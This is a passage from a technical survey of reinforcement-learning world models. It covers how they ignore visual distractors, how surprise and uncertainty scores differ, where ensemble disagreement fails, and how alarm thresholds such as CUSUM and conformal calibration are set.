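The strongest successor so far is VIBES, which Freed and colleagues published in November 2026. It replaces Dreamer's reconstruction loss with an objective that training maximises. With $z_t$ for the code, it is

$$\sum_t \log \frac{p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{p_{\text{adv}}(z_t \mid \text{full history})} + \log p(r_t \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The last term requires the code to predict the reward. The fraction compares two predictions of the code. One uses the previous code and action, and the other comes from an "adversary" network that also sees all the earlier frames. If running a red light lowers the reward, the code at the junction has to contain the light's colour. If the previous code left out something that helps predict that colour, the adversary can still find it in the earlier frames and will predict better. The fraction then shrinks,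 which pushes the encoder to keep the missing information.

A bottleneck, rather than a penalty in this objective, pushes the encoder to discard irrelevant information. The encoder adds a fixed amount of noise to a fixed-length vector, which limits how much information the code can hold. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover the bottleneck, so the evidence for it is experimental. They tested their agents on the Distracting Control Suite with background videos not seen in training.

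| Agent | Mean of six tasks | Reacher | Ball in Cup | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 844 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 593 | 556 |
| Hybrid RSSM | 599 | 598 | 591 | 611 |
| VIBES network with pixel reconstruction | 417 | 360 | 144 | 639 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 103 | 547 |

VIBES had a higher mean score than all ten earlier methods in the comparison, but almost all of its lead over Hybrid RSSM comes from Reacher and Ball in Cup. Adding reconstruction back to the same network lowered scores by 284 points on average, which is fairly direct evidence for the capacity problem. However, it raised the score on Walker, and Freed and colleagues do not establish when reconstruction remains competitive.

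On Realistic ManiSkill, where the background changes between episodes but stays still within each one, VIBES did not beat DreamerV3. VIBES scored 562 and 757, while DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851. The differences were not statistically significant, and VIBES used less than a third of the parameters. A DreamerV3 with only 0.7 million parameters scored 435 and 105, so a larger network seems able to represent both the task and a still background. The larger DreamerV3 did represent the background. On Lift Cube, 41% of the nearest neighbours of its latent states came from the same background scene, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected by chance.

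A world model can now do without reconstruction and still perform as well on ordinary tasks. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026), a version of Dreamer that predicts its own continuous representations instead, matched the original on the survival game Crafter, where earlier reconstruction-free variants had done worse.

### Joint-embedding models

LeWM and DINO-WM, from the Push-T tests, are joint-embedding models. They predict the encoded version of the next frame instead of its pixels, so they gain nothing from encoding unpredictable detail, but predictable detail still distracts them. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) trained such models on videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. The models tracked the dot when the noise changed at every frame but lost it when the noise stayed fixed throughout each video. Models trained to reconstruct pixels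 handled both kinds of noise except at the highest noise levels.

The paper traces the failure to a shortcut in which the encoder copies the fixed background and the predictor returns its input unchanged, making the prediction error exactly zero. Because every video has a different background, the codes also vary enough to satisfy the extra losses meant to stop the encoder from giving every image the same code. On dash-cam footage, the same shortcut could produce a model of the clouds instead of the traffic. *H-JEPA* (2026) notes that a predictably moving distractor, such as a clock or a fan, causes the same problem as a still background. For models that learn by distinguishing the true next frame from alternatives, *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) proposes taking the alternatives from the same recording, where the slow noise is identical and so can't help identify the true frame.

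Another approach ties the code to the agent's actions. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, train a network to infer the agent's action from two successive codes, which forces the encoder to keep whatever the agent can influence. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, go further and split the code into controllable and uncontrollable parts, with the planner using only the controllable part. They compared success rates on clean images with the success rates of models trained and tested on images with two coloured rectangles sliding along the edges.

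| Task | LeWM | Sensorimotor model | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86% → 7% | 66% → 10% | 61% → 48% |
| Push-T | 96% → 1% | 83% → 86% | 78% → 87% |
| TwoRoom | 87% → 33% | 99% → 98% | 95% → 95% |
| OGBench Cube | 74% → 42% | 84% → 84% | 81% → 85% |

CF-JEPA was the only model that kept working on all four tasks, although on clean images it did much worse than LeWM on Reacher and Push-T. The Cube results are weak evidence about perception because that task's controller moves the gripper straight to the goal, and the success rate did not change even when Byrd and colleagues covered the whole scene.

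In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) added up to 30 moving cells that the agent could not influence to a grid world, and measured how much the model's predictions differed between actions. The difference shrank from about 1.28 to 0.002, so the model predicted nearly the same future whatever the agent did. The validation loss kept improving, so anyone who monitored only prediction error would have concluded that the model was getting better.

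One remedy is to subtract the average prediction over all actions from the prediction for each action. If the model predicts that a feature will change by 7 under braking and by 9 under coasting, the subtraction leaves −1 and +1. A billboard that adds 5 to both predictions also adds 5 to the average, so the result stays the same. The subtraction requires no retraining, but it cannot remove a distractor that responds to the agent's actions, such as the coloured grids in Reafferent Control.

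### When a filter discards the traffic light

Using controllability to judge relevance is risky because an agent may need information about things it cannot control. A driver cannot influence a traffic light, for example, but the light determines the right action. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tested this case with small images in which one patch is randomly bright or dark. The agent cannot affect the patch and earns a reward only if its action matches the patch's state. A linear classifier reading the code of a joint-embedding model identified that state 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Objectives based on actions did no better (52%), and enlarging the code from 16 to 1,024 dimensions barely helped.

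Pixel reconstruction preserved the patch perfectly but also kept all the irrelevant detail. Adding reward prediction to the joint-embedding model preserved the patch perfectly too, and left the irrelevant features out. Labelling just 2% of the transitions with rewards raised the classifier's accuracy to 77%. The experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is, because the patch was deliberately unpredictable, while real traffic lights follow cycles. The result is a reason to use methods that draw on the reward, such as Hybrid RSSM and VIBES. Freed and colleagues suspect that the same issue explains their large lead on Reacher, where the agent cannot move the goal but needs to know where it is.

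A model that keeps only the information one reward function requires may lack information the next task needs. Freed and colleagues say that VIBES has to relearn its representation when the reward changes.

### How far broader training reaches

All these methods learn what to ignore from their training data, so the data must contain the distractor or something like it. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) reports that objects that were rare in training often warp or vanish within a few frames of a predicted rollout.

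The obvious way to make a world model ignore distractors is to train it on more varied data. Data augmentation alters training images at random, for example by cropping them or changing their colours, so that the model learns that such changes do not matter. Domain randomisation varies the appearance of the whole scene, and sensor dropout randomly removes the input from entire sensors. An advantage of this approach is that the extra work ends with training. PSP uses its segmentation network and adversary only during training, and the deployed agent is an ordinary DreamerV3 with no alarm threshold to set. VIBES's results on unseen videos also show that the training distractors need not match the later ones exactly.

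*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more varied training data helps a world model ignore distractors, by randomising the backgrounds in 40% of DINO-WM's training data for a maze task. Success on the original background did not fall (82%, compared with 80% without randomisation). Two milder background changes had no effect, but randomisation only partly protected the model against a strong colour gradient outside the randomised range. Under that gradient, the model lost 22% of its successes, compared with 40% without randomisation.

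Their own method adds a bisimulation loss to pretrained image features. Its performance did not drop under the strong gradient, even though it was trained on the maze without altered backgrounds. This is the best evidence here that training need not anticipate each distractor. However, when the encoder was trained from scratch, performance dropped 29% on average across the five visual changes, so the robustness seems to depend on features learned from a very large and varied image collection. Each condition had 50 trials, too few for differences of a few points to mean much.

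More exposure to distractors does not always help, either. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added up to eight moving objects that resembled the target, and tested each model with the same number of distractors it had trained with. With eight, the existing joint-embedding models retained an average of 42% of the success rate they had without distractors. ConfigWM, which uses a written description of the task to decide what to encode, retained 84%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the description specified which object mattered and ConfigWM's encoder had trained on matched pairs of cluttered and clean images. Still, when several objects look and move alike, the model needs information that identifies the target, which more footage does not provide.

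Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers choose their own videos, shapes and tasks. VIBES scored 701 on the Distracting Control Suite, where each task has a maximum of 1,000, so there is clear room for improvement.

These benchmarks also mostly keep the task visible. Byrd and colleagues placed their rectangles where they would not cover it, and they say their method would not work if something did. An encoder that has learned to ignore billboards can still find a red light beside one, but when glare whitens the whole frame, the image no longer contains the light's colour. The agent then has to get the colour from its memory of earlier frames or from another sensor.

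## How surprise is measured

An agent has to detect that glare has ruined a camera frame before it can fall back on its memory or another sensor. Researchers use at least six scores for this and loosely call most of them surprise or uncertainty. The scores measure different things, so a disturbance that changes one score sharply may barely affect another.

### Six scores

**Bayesian surprise** needs only the prior and posterior over the current code. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, split it into two terms:

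$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = H[q,p] - H[q].$$

The cross-entropy $H[q,p]$ is large when the prior gave little probability to the codes that are likely under the posterior. The entropy $H[q]$, which is subtracted, is large when the posterior is spread over many codes. A confident and unexpected posterior therefore scores highest, and a washed-out frame scores lower if the encoder produces a spread-out posterior for it. Mazzaglia and colleagues wanted an exploration reward that took little computation. Earlier methods either updated the model at every step to measure how far each observation changed the network's weights, or trained several models.

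**One-step latent prediction error** is the distance between the predicted code $\hat z_t$ and the code $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new frame:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert_2.$$

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses this score to make a safety filter more cautious. The score also works for models such as DINO-WM, which output a single prediction and so have no prior to compare with a posterior. In a DreamerV3-style agent, however, both codes may be random samples. If the prior and posterior each give "green" and "red" a probability of 0.5, the Bayesian surprise is zero, but the two samples differ half the time.

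Sampling can also lose information. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested which of six internal quantities in DreamerV3 revealed a task-relevant variable. Only the numbers that define the posterior distribution did so at all four training checkpoints. The sampled code failed at every checkpoint, and drawing up to 1,024 samples did not eliminate the difference. This favours scores that compare whole distributions.

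A latent distance also gives no extra weight to the features that matter for the task. Vakalis changed the actions of a simulated cheetah and compared the real effects five steps later with LeWM's predictions. Across three checkpoints, the predicted change in the latent state pointed in nearly the right direction (cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89). But the part that represented the cheetah's speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large, which a general measure of latent error would have missed.

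**Multi-step error** compares a longer forecast with the observations and rewards that follow. **Reconstruction error** compares a frame with the model's decoded version of it, without any forecast. For their rejection method, Zollicoffer and colleagues compute it with an empty memory $h_0$, so only the current frame affects the score. This prevents a damaged memory from distorting the score, but it also means the score can't detect a clear image that contradicts what the agent just saw.

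**Normalised error** divides the prediction error by the standard deviation the model predicts. An error of 10 cm is minor if the model predicted a spread of 20 cm, but serious if it predicted 1 cm. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) lists a related score that subtracts a multiple of the predicted variance from the squared error. Both scores depend on the model predicting the right spread, but according to the survey *World Models* (2026), a single network tends to be overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs.

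The survey presents ensembles as the practical remedy. **Ensemble disagreement** is the spread among several models' predictions. It is the only one of the six measures that needs no new observation, so a planner can compute it for a future that has only been predicted.

| Score | Formula | What it compares | Extra cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | $\mathrm{KL}[q \,\Vert\, p]$ | Distributions before and after the frame | A small network and a short sum | Strange frames that leave the distribution unchanged |
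| One-step latent error | $\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert_2$ | Predicted and encoded codes | Almost none | Errors in a small but important part of the code |
| Multi-step error | $\frac1n\sum_i \lvert\hat x_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\rvert$ | A forecast and what followed | $n$ predicted and decoded steps at every time step | Faults that affect few variables |
| Reconstruction error | $\frac1N\sum_i \lvert x_t^{(i)}-\hat x_t^{(i)}\rvert$ | A frame and its decoded version | A decoder pass, plus an encoder pass if the memory is empty | Changed behaviour in ordinary-looking scenes |
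| Normalised error | $\lvert x-\mu\rvert/\sigma$ | The error and the predicted spread | A model that predicts its own spread | Errors hidden by too wide a spread |
| Ensemble disagreement | $\mathrm{Var}_i[f_i(z,a)]$ | Several models' predictions | Several trained models | Errors that all the models share |

### Why the choice of score changes the ranking

Suppose a driving model predicts a distance one step ahead in each of three events. In the first, a cyclist wobbles. In the second, the car travels further than expected because its brakes are weak. In the third, another car moves through a type of junction the model has never seen. The numbers below are invented.

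| Event | Error | Predicted standard deviation | Normalised error | Ensemble spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist wobbles | 60 cm | 40 cm | 1.5 | 1 cm |
| Brakes are weak | 20 cm | 5 cm | 4.0 | 1 cm |
| Junction is unfamiliar | 10 cm | 20 cm | 0.5 | 33 cm |

The cyclist ranks first by raw error, the brakes by normalised error and the junction by ensemble spread. If an agent could respond to only one of these events, its response would depend on the score it used.

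Bayesian surprise may agree with the normalised error here. When the prior and posterior are bell curves of equal width, it equals half the square of the normalised error, which gives about 1.1, 8.0 and 0.1 nats. But the posterior is often much narrower than the prior, because seeing something removes most of the uncertainty about it. Suppose the cyclist appears exactly where the model predicted, and the encoder locates the bicycle to within a standard deviation of 1 cm. The normalised error is then zero, but the Bayesian surprise is about 3.2 nats because the frame made the bicycle's position much more certain.

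### Randomness and ignorance

The cyclist illustrates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world or the sensors and can't be removed with more data. Even another thousand hours of video won't show which way a cyclist will wobble next. The unfamiliar junction illustrates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and can be reduced with more experience. A few hours at the junction might be enough for the model to learn how traffic moves there.

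Hou and colleagues write the next observation as $o' = g(s',a) + \epsilon$, where $g$ is the part that a model can learn and $\epsilon$ is noise. A model that has learned $g$ perfectly still makes an error of $\epsilon$ at every step. Agents that explore by seeking out prediction errors can therefore get stuck in front of a television showing static, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. An agent that treats prediction error as a warning would instead raise an alarm every day at a busy playground, although nothing there is new or broken.

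Raw prediction error mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, whether it is measured in latent states, observations or rewards. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) notes that longer predictions bring in more randomness, so multi-step errors are harder to interpret. Reconstruction error has a milder form of the problem, because even familiar static is hard to reproduce from a compact code. Normalised error allows for randomness if the model predicts the right spread.

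Mazzaglia and colleagues argue that Bayesian surprise largely avoids the problem, for much the same reason that Baldi gave for television static. Their argument holds if the code doesn't record the static, but a fair coin that the agent can see clearly remains surprising. The prior is (0.5, 0.5) and the posterior after the toss is close to (1, 0), so the surprise is about $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, on every toss. Mazzaglia and colleagues found their score resilient in tasks with random transitions, but its resilience in another agent probably depends on how much of the randomness the encoder keeps.

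Ensembles separate the two kinds better. Once every member has learned that the coin is fair, they all make the same prediction and the disagreement disappears, even though each of them is still wrong about individual tosses. With limited data the separation is less clean, because the members' averages also scatter more where the world is noisier. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore subtract the randomness that the members themselves predict:

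$$u = H\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_k p_k\Big) - \tfrac1K\sum_k H(p_k).$$

The first term is the entropy of the $K$ members' pooled prediction, which contains both kinds of uncertainty. The second is their average individual entropy, which covers only the randomness. If two members both give a light a 50% chance of being red, the terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If one member says 90% and the other 10%, the pooled prediction is still 50%, but $u$ is about 0.37 nats. (This example uses Shannon's entropy. Seo and colleagues use a variant, Rényi entropy, which has an exact formula for mixtures of bell curves.)

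They tested several scores on a simulated car whose training data never included the unsafe region. They used each score to train a monitor that labels states safe or unsafe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe ones, was 0.94 with the formula above, 0.93 with the plain variance of the ensemble's predictions, and 0.83 with the predicted randomness alone. The formula and the plain variance differed more when a robot arm had to pull a block out of a stack. Failure rates were similar, at 20% with the formula and 18% with the variance, but the robot left 8% of attempts unfinished with the formula and 28% with the variance. The variance mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, which mostly made the robot too cautious.

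Whether more data would improve a model's predictions also depends on the model's inputs. Khan and Šiljak (2026) point out in *Nothing to Disagree About* that anything a model can't identify from its inputs is indistinguishable from noise for that model, even if it is perfectly regular. For example, footage from cars with weak brakes would help only a model that infers how good a car's brakes are from its recent motion.

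### Forecasts over 16 steps

In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach tested the multi-step score on fully trained DreamerV3 agents. At each time step, the world model imagines the next $n=16$ steps, as it does in training, and decodes them into observations $\hat x$ and rewards $\hat r$. Sixteen real steps later, the agent computes

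$$e_{\text{obs},t} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert\hat x_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\rvert, \qquad e_{\text{rew},t} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert\hat r_{t+i}-r_{t+i}\rvert.$$

A situation unfamiliar to the world model is assumed to be unfamiliar to the policy too, because both learned from the same data. After a disturbance, the real actions may differ from the imagined ones, so the surprise score can reflect changes in the agent's behaviour as well as errors in the model.

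| Test | Change | Observation error before | Observation error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker | Gravity up 50% at step 500 | 2 or less | Rises with each fall |
| Simulated robot arm | Elbow gear ratio tripled at step 480 | About 0.4 | About 1.0 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Sudden push at step 240 | Below 0.25 | Peak above 0.5, then back to normal |
| Real quadcopter | Blow with a broomstick near step 205 | Larger fluctuations than in simulation | Clear peak, then back to its earlier level |

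The tasks have different observations, so the levels are not comparable between rows.

When gravity increased, the walker dropped to its knees, then kept trying to stand and falling again. Its reward error, which had been negligible, clearly rose. The arm's reward error rose sharply too, as its oscillating hand shook the ball it was supposed to hold still. But the arm's observation error had reached about 1.5 early in the run, when the arm was picking up the ball and nothing was wrong. It reached only 1.0 after the elbow broke, so a fixed threshold on observation error high enough to avoid flagging the pickup would have missed the fault.

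The quadcopter weighed 600 g and flew around the corners of a one-metre square. Its model had learned in simulation, and the real quadcopter probably climbed more slowly than the simulated one, so the predicted vertical velocity was off throughout the real flight. Part of the error on a real robot may therefore come from the simulator's inaccuracy. Such errors can be useful during development, and Domberg and Schildbach used them to find flipped coordinate axes and delayed sensor readings. Reward error did not reliably indicate the blow. It rose slightly in simulation and fell slightly in reality, because the reward depended on how far the quadcopter was from its next waypoint when the blow came.

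Some of the tested changes were hard to distinguish from noise in the average error but were often clear in individual variables. A global change such as stronger gravity tends to cause small errors in many variables, whereas a local fault causes large errors in a few. With the faulty elbow, the largest mismatch was in the elbow's own rotational velocity, and the wrist's rotation hardly differed from the prediction. In a hypothetical case where one of 24 variables is off by 2.4 and the rest are unaffected, the average error rises by only 0.1.

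Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring individual variables or small groups of them. RIQN, an older ensemble method that Zollicoffer and colleagues used as a baseline for novelty detection, does this. For each feature, it calculates the average distance between its sampled predictions and the observation, then tracks that distance for signs of change. With camera input, a map of the error at every pixel can serve the same purpose. When a force pushed a simulated lunar lander sideways, the map showed where the spacecraft had departed from its predicted path.

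A large error doesn't necessarily mean danger. In a car, an unexpected sideways movement is usually more serious than an equally large error in forward position, which the driver can easily correct, but both count equally in the score. Domberg and Schildbach say that prediction error must be interpreted further before it can serve as a measure of safety. They illustrate the method with individual runs and give no false positive rates, so their results provide little evidence of how reliable it would be as an alarm.

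### When an ensemble agrees on the wrong prediction

Ensemble disagreement could in principle warn the agent before it acts, but only if it stays high as an imagined future becomes inaccurate. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does in the recurrent state-space model that Dreamer uses.

Berger and colleagues trained agents on four Control Suite tasks, with five runs per task, using both continuous codes and categorical ones like DreamerV3's. For each run, they trained an ensemble of five extra networks to predict the next latent state. They then selected the starting states where the networks' predictions disagreed least and most, and used the world model to predict 50 steps from each. They replayed the actions from these predicted sequences in the simulator and measured how much the body positions decoded from the latent states differed from the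 true ones.

The physical error grew whether the model started from a familiar or an unfamiliar state. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low and steady when the starting state was familiar. When it was unfamiliar, disagreement started high, detecting the unfamiliar state, but fell to the same low level within a few imagined steps, even as the physical error accumulated.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's transitions pull an imagined rollout back toward latent states that were common in training. For example, suppose a car skids on ice, which was absent from its model's training data. After a few predicted steps, the rollout may look like ordinary driving on a dry road. Every member of the ensemble was trained on plenty of dry roads, so their predictions agree, although the real car is still sliding. When an ensemble predicted body positions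 directly, without a latent state, its predictions from an unfamiliar start became unstable and its uncertainty was high, so the failure was at least visible.

The effect may also make plans look better than they are. Imagined rollouts systematically overestimated rewards in these tasks, while predictions that started from a fresh observation at every step were accurate. A trained policy does well much of the time, so the states that rollouts drift toward may tend to have high rewards.

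Berger and colleagues base the attractor on two-dimensional plots of the latent space, which they describe as qualitative evidence. They also chose the unfamiliar starts for their high disagreement, so some of the later fall in disagreement could be regression to the mean. Regression to the mean can't explain the familiar starts, where errors grew and disagreement never rose. Berger and colleagues suspect the cause is how these models learn their latent space, in which case a better uncertainty estimate would not be enough to fix the problem.

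When Seo and colleagues used their world model to simulate a car driving into a region missing from its training data, the model predicted that the car would teleport to a safe place. Their safety monitor recognised 56% of unsafe states when it scored only how unusual the predicted latent state was, because the predicted states looked normal. It recognised 87% when the score also took account of the action that led to the state.

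Khan and Šiljak did not find the attractor in DINO-WM. Over 50 imagined steps of Push-T, the disagreement among three predictors kept rising roughly in line with the number of steps, but its rank correlation with the error in the block's position fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by step 15. Vakalis tested five predictors that also used a frozen image encoder, and found that their disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with latent prediction error on behaviour from a task policy and only 0.027 on random behaviour. Disagreement seems to rank errors well mainly for short predictions close to the training data.

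Khan and Šiljak also changed the simulated world partway through 200 runs and compared each with an otherwise identical run without the change. This time the ensemble predicted one step at a time from real frames, so its input could reflect the change. On a slippery floor, the physical error rose to 2.79 times its usual level and the one-step latent error to 2.08 times, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. When the block was shoved 80 pixels, the latent error flagged 85% of runs and disagreement flagged 6%, barely above its 5% rate with no change. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did. Cao and Bansal likewise saw disagreement stay low when a simulated car reached a slippery patch.

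The main problem on the slippery floor was in the predictors rather than the image encoder, since a small classifier could often detect the change from the encoded frames (AUROC 0.77). The predictors made almost no use of the block's motion. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames in the input with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of movement, the latent error changed by no more than about 3%. In the training data, the block normally moved only while the agent was pushing it, so the predictors had little need for motion to make good predictions. All three members had this same flaw, so adding more of the same kind would probably not help.

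The three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model, so the exact alarm rates might change with longer training. However, the published model ignored motion in the same way. The experiment covers one task and one type of world model, and the simulator had no randomness, so it doesn't show how disagreement behaves with noisy sensors.

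## Deciding when surprise should raise an alarm

Someone has to choose the surprise score at which the agent raises an alarm. A low threshold lets the agent react quickly to a real change but also makes it brake unnecessarily. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer, but a real change then takes longer to detect or goes undetected. Suppose a car checks its surprise 20 times a second. A false positive rate of 1% per check means a false alarm every five seconds on average, and even 0.01% means one about every eight minutes. A delay of 20 checks also matters, because at 50 km/h the car travels about 14 metres in that time.

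### A good score can still warn too late

AUROC is the chance that a disturbed case scores higher than a clean one. It doesn't involve a threshold, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) illustrates this by testing eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with nine kinds of disturbance, from noisy sensors to a stuck engine control. Each disturbance began at step 166 of an episode that lasted up to 500 steps.

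PEDM had the best mean AUROC of the detectors (0.874). It is an ensemble that predicts the next state, and its score is the smallest error among its sampled predictions. Its average delay was 272 steps, compared with 334 for a detector that never raises an alarm. PEDM's threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data. Disturbed steps usually scored higher than clean steps at the same point in the episode, but they seldom exceeded that threshold. A simpler detector, which computes descriptive statistics over the last few steps, had a slightly lower AUROC (0.839) but an average delay of only 49 steps.

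Lowering PEDM's threshold would have made it detect disturbances faster, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of disturbed steps would also have flagged 38% of clean ones.

Mittag and colleagues also found that tests can overrate a detector whose score rises during an episode even when nothing goes wrong. One such detector appeared to separate "before" from "after" with an AUROC of 0.812 on episodes with no disturbance. When they compared disturbed steps with clean steps from the same point in the episode, its mean AUROC dropped from 0.901 to 0.539, barely above chance.

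### Fixed, accumulated and calibrated thresholds

The simplest rule raises an alarm when surprise exceeds its normal average by a fixed number of standard deviations:

$$s_t > \mu + c\,\sigma.$$

Surprise is never negative and has occasional large spikes, so a bell curve describes it poorly. Without an assumption about the shape of its distribution, the only guarantee is that the false positive rate is at most $1/(1+c^2)$, which is 10% for $c=3$. If surprise did follow a bell curve, the rate for $c=3$ would be about 0.13%, or one false alarm every 37 seconds in the car.

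This rule also judges every step in isolation. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises existing online detectors for doing so and points to the cumulative sum method, CUSUM, from statistics. CUSUM keeps a running total of how far a score $e_t$ exceeds its normal average $\nu$:

$$g_t = \max(0,\ g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k).$$

The slack $k$ makes the total shrink in normal conditions. Suppose surprise averages 0.5 nats, the slack is 0.25, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 1.0. Weak brakes then raise surprise to 1.0 on every step. The total grows by 0.25 per step, so the alarm goes off on the fourth step. A single spike of 1.6 lifts the total to only 0.85, and four normal steps bring it back to zero. A fixed threshold of 1.2 would flag the spike but miss the brakes. Doubling the CUSUM threshold would delay the alarm for the brakes to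 the eighth step. A rise in surprise smaller than the slack never accumulates, which is one way gradual drift can escape detection.

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used CUSUM to turn the prediction errors of RIQN, the older ensemble method, into alarms. Across seven simulated environments, RIQN's average delay ranged from about 3 to 7 steps, but it raised alarms on 7% to 17% of normal steps. Some of the quick detections may therefore have been false alarms that happened to come just after the change. Danesh and Fern say the false alarm rate needs to improve by orders of magnitude. Longer forecasts helped with slow sensor drift, but forecasting 10 steps ahead adds at least 10 steps of delay.

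Accumulating evidence, as CUSUM does, only helps if the score responds to the change and has a stable normal level. In the LunarLander tests, CUSUM had a mean AUROC of 0.495, and it was not the best detector even for gradually changing physics, which should suit it well. The normal level probably varied because a landing has distinct phases. The same problem would arise with Domberg and Schildbach's robot arm, whose error peaked while it was picking up the ball normally.

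Conformal calibration starts from the false alarm rate that the operator will accept, $\alpha$, and works back to a threshold:

1. Collect $n$ normal runs that played no part in training.
2. Reduce each run to one number, such as its highest surprise.
3. Sort these numbers from lowest to highest and use the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold.

With 19 runs and $\alpha = 0.10$, the threshold is the 18th number, the second highest. A new normal run's number is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions around the existing numbers, and two of those positions are above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm during the whole run is therefore at most 10%, whatever the distribution of surprise.

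This guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the probabilities. If the calibration runs come from dry roads and the car then drives in rain, the guarantee no longer applies. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold during operation to compensate. The number of calibration runs also limits how low $\alpha$ can be. With seven runs, $\alpha$ cannot be below 12.5%, and an $\alpha$ of 1% requires at least 99 runs. Calibrating on normal runs also does not guarantee that the alarm will catch any faults.

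### A threshold computed from the frame itself

Zollicoffer and colleagues object that tuning a threshold requires at least some idea of the changes to come, while a novelty is by definition something that nobody anticipated. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, they replace the tuned threshold with a quantity that the world model computes afresh for every frame. The procedure is as follows:

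1. Compute the prior $p(z\mid h)$, the posterior $q(z\mid h,x)$ and the Bayesian surprise between them as usual.
2. Run the encoder on the same frame with an empty memory $h_0$. Its output, $q(z\mid h_0,x)$, reflects only what the frame shows.
3. Run the dynamics predictor on the empty memory. Its output, $p(z\mid h_0)$, reflects neither the frame nor the past.
4. Raise an alarm if the following inequality fails:

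$$\mathrm{KL}[q(z\mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid h)] \le \mathrm{KL}[q(z\mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid h_0)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(z\mid h,x)\,\|\,q(z\mid h_0,x)].$$

The left side, the surprise, measures how much the frame adds to what the memory already predicts. The right side measures how much closer the frame alone comes to the full posterior than an uninformed guess does. In other words, a frame should add less to a good memory than to an empty one.

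The table shows two cases in which a single variable encodes the traffic light. The numbers are invented, and each pair gives the probabilities of "green" and "red". In both cases the memory indicates a red light.

| | Clear red light | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, $p(z\mid h)$ | (0.05, 0.95) | (0.05, 0.95) |
| Posterior, $q(z\mid h,x)$ | (0.02, 0.98) | (0.90, 0.10) |
| Frame with empty memory, $q(z\mid h_0,x)$ | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.60, 0.40) |
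| Empty memory alone, $p(z\mid h_0)$ | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Surprise (left side) | 0.012 | 2.376 |
| First term on the right | 0.595 | 0.368 |
| Second term on the right | 0.051 | 0.226 |
| Threshold (right side) | 0.544 | 0.142 |
| Result | No alarm | Alarm |

If the encoder had read the glare as (0.2, 0.8) with an empty memory, the threshold would have been −0.778. Surprise is never negative, so a negative threshold always triggers an alarm.

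With only one variable, the rule would also flag a light that really does turn red. In the earlier example, the surprise was 1.76 nats and the threshold was at most about 0.37. But DreamerV2's code has 32 variables, and their divergences add up. If the other 31 behaved like the clear red light in the table, the total surprise would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 17.2, so there would be no alarm. Summing over many variables might therefore keep false alarms rare in practice, but it could also hide a fault that affects only a few of them.

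### What the derivation proves

Some of this is exact. The right side of the inequality equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid h,x)}\left[\ln\frac{q(z\mid h_0,x)}{p(z\mid h_0)}\right],$$

and the automatic alarm for a negative threshold follows from the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative.

Normal frames have regularly been observed to satisfy the inequality. Zollicoffer and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee, but it assumes that training has reduced the surprise to exactly zero and that the model matches the true distributions. Even then, the inequality holds only if the expectation above is not negative.

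The evidence for the regularity comes from comparing surprise with the threshold during training. In MiniGrid, surprise starts above the threshold, so the rule would flag everything. As the model learns, the threshold rises above the surprise and stays there. Zollicoffer and colleagues saw the same ordering in trained agents on Atari games. They also acknowledge that KL divergence is not a true distance and does not obey the triangle inequality, so a frame can violate the rule even when nothing is new.

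### Tests in MiniGrid, Atari and DeepMind Control

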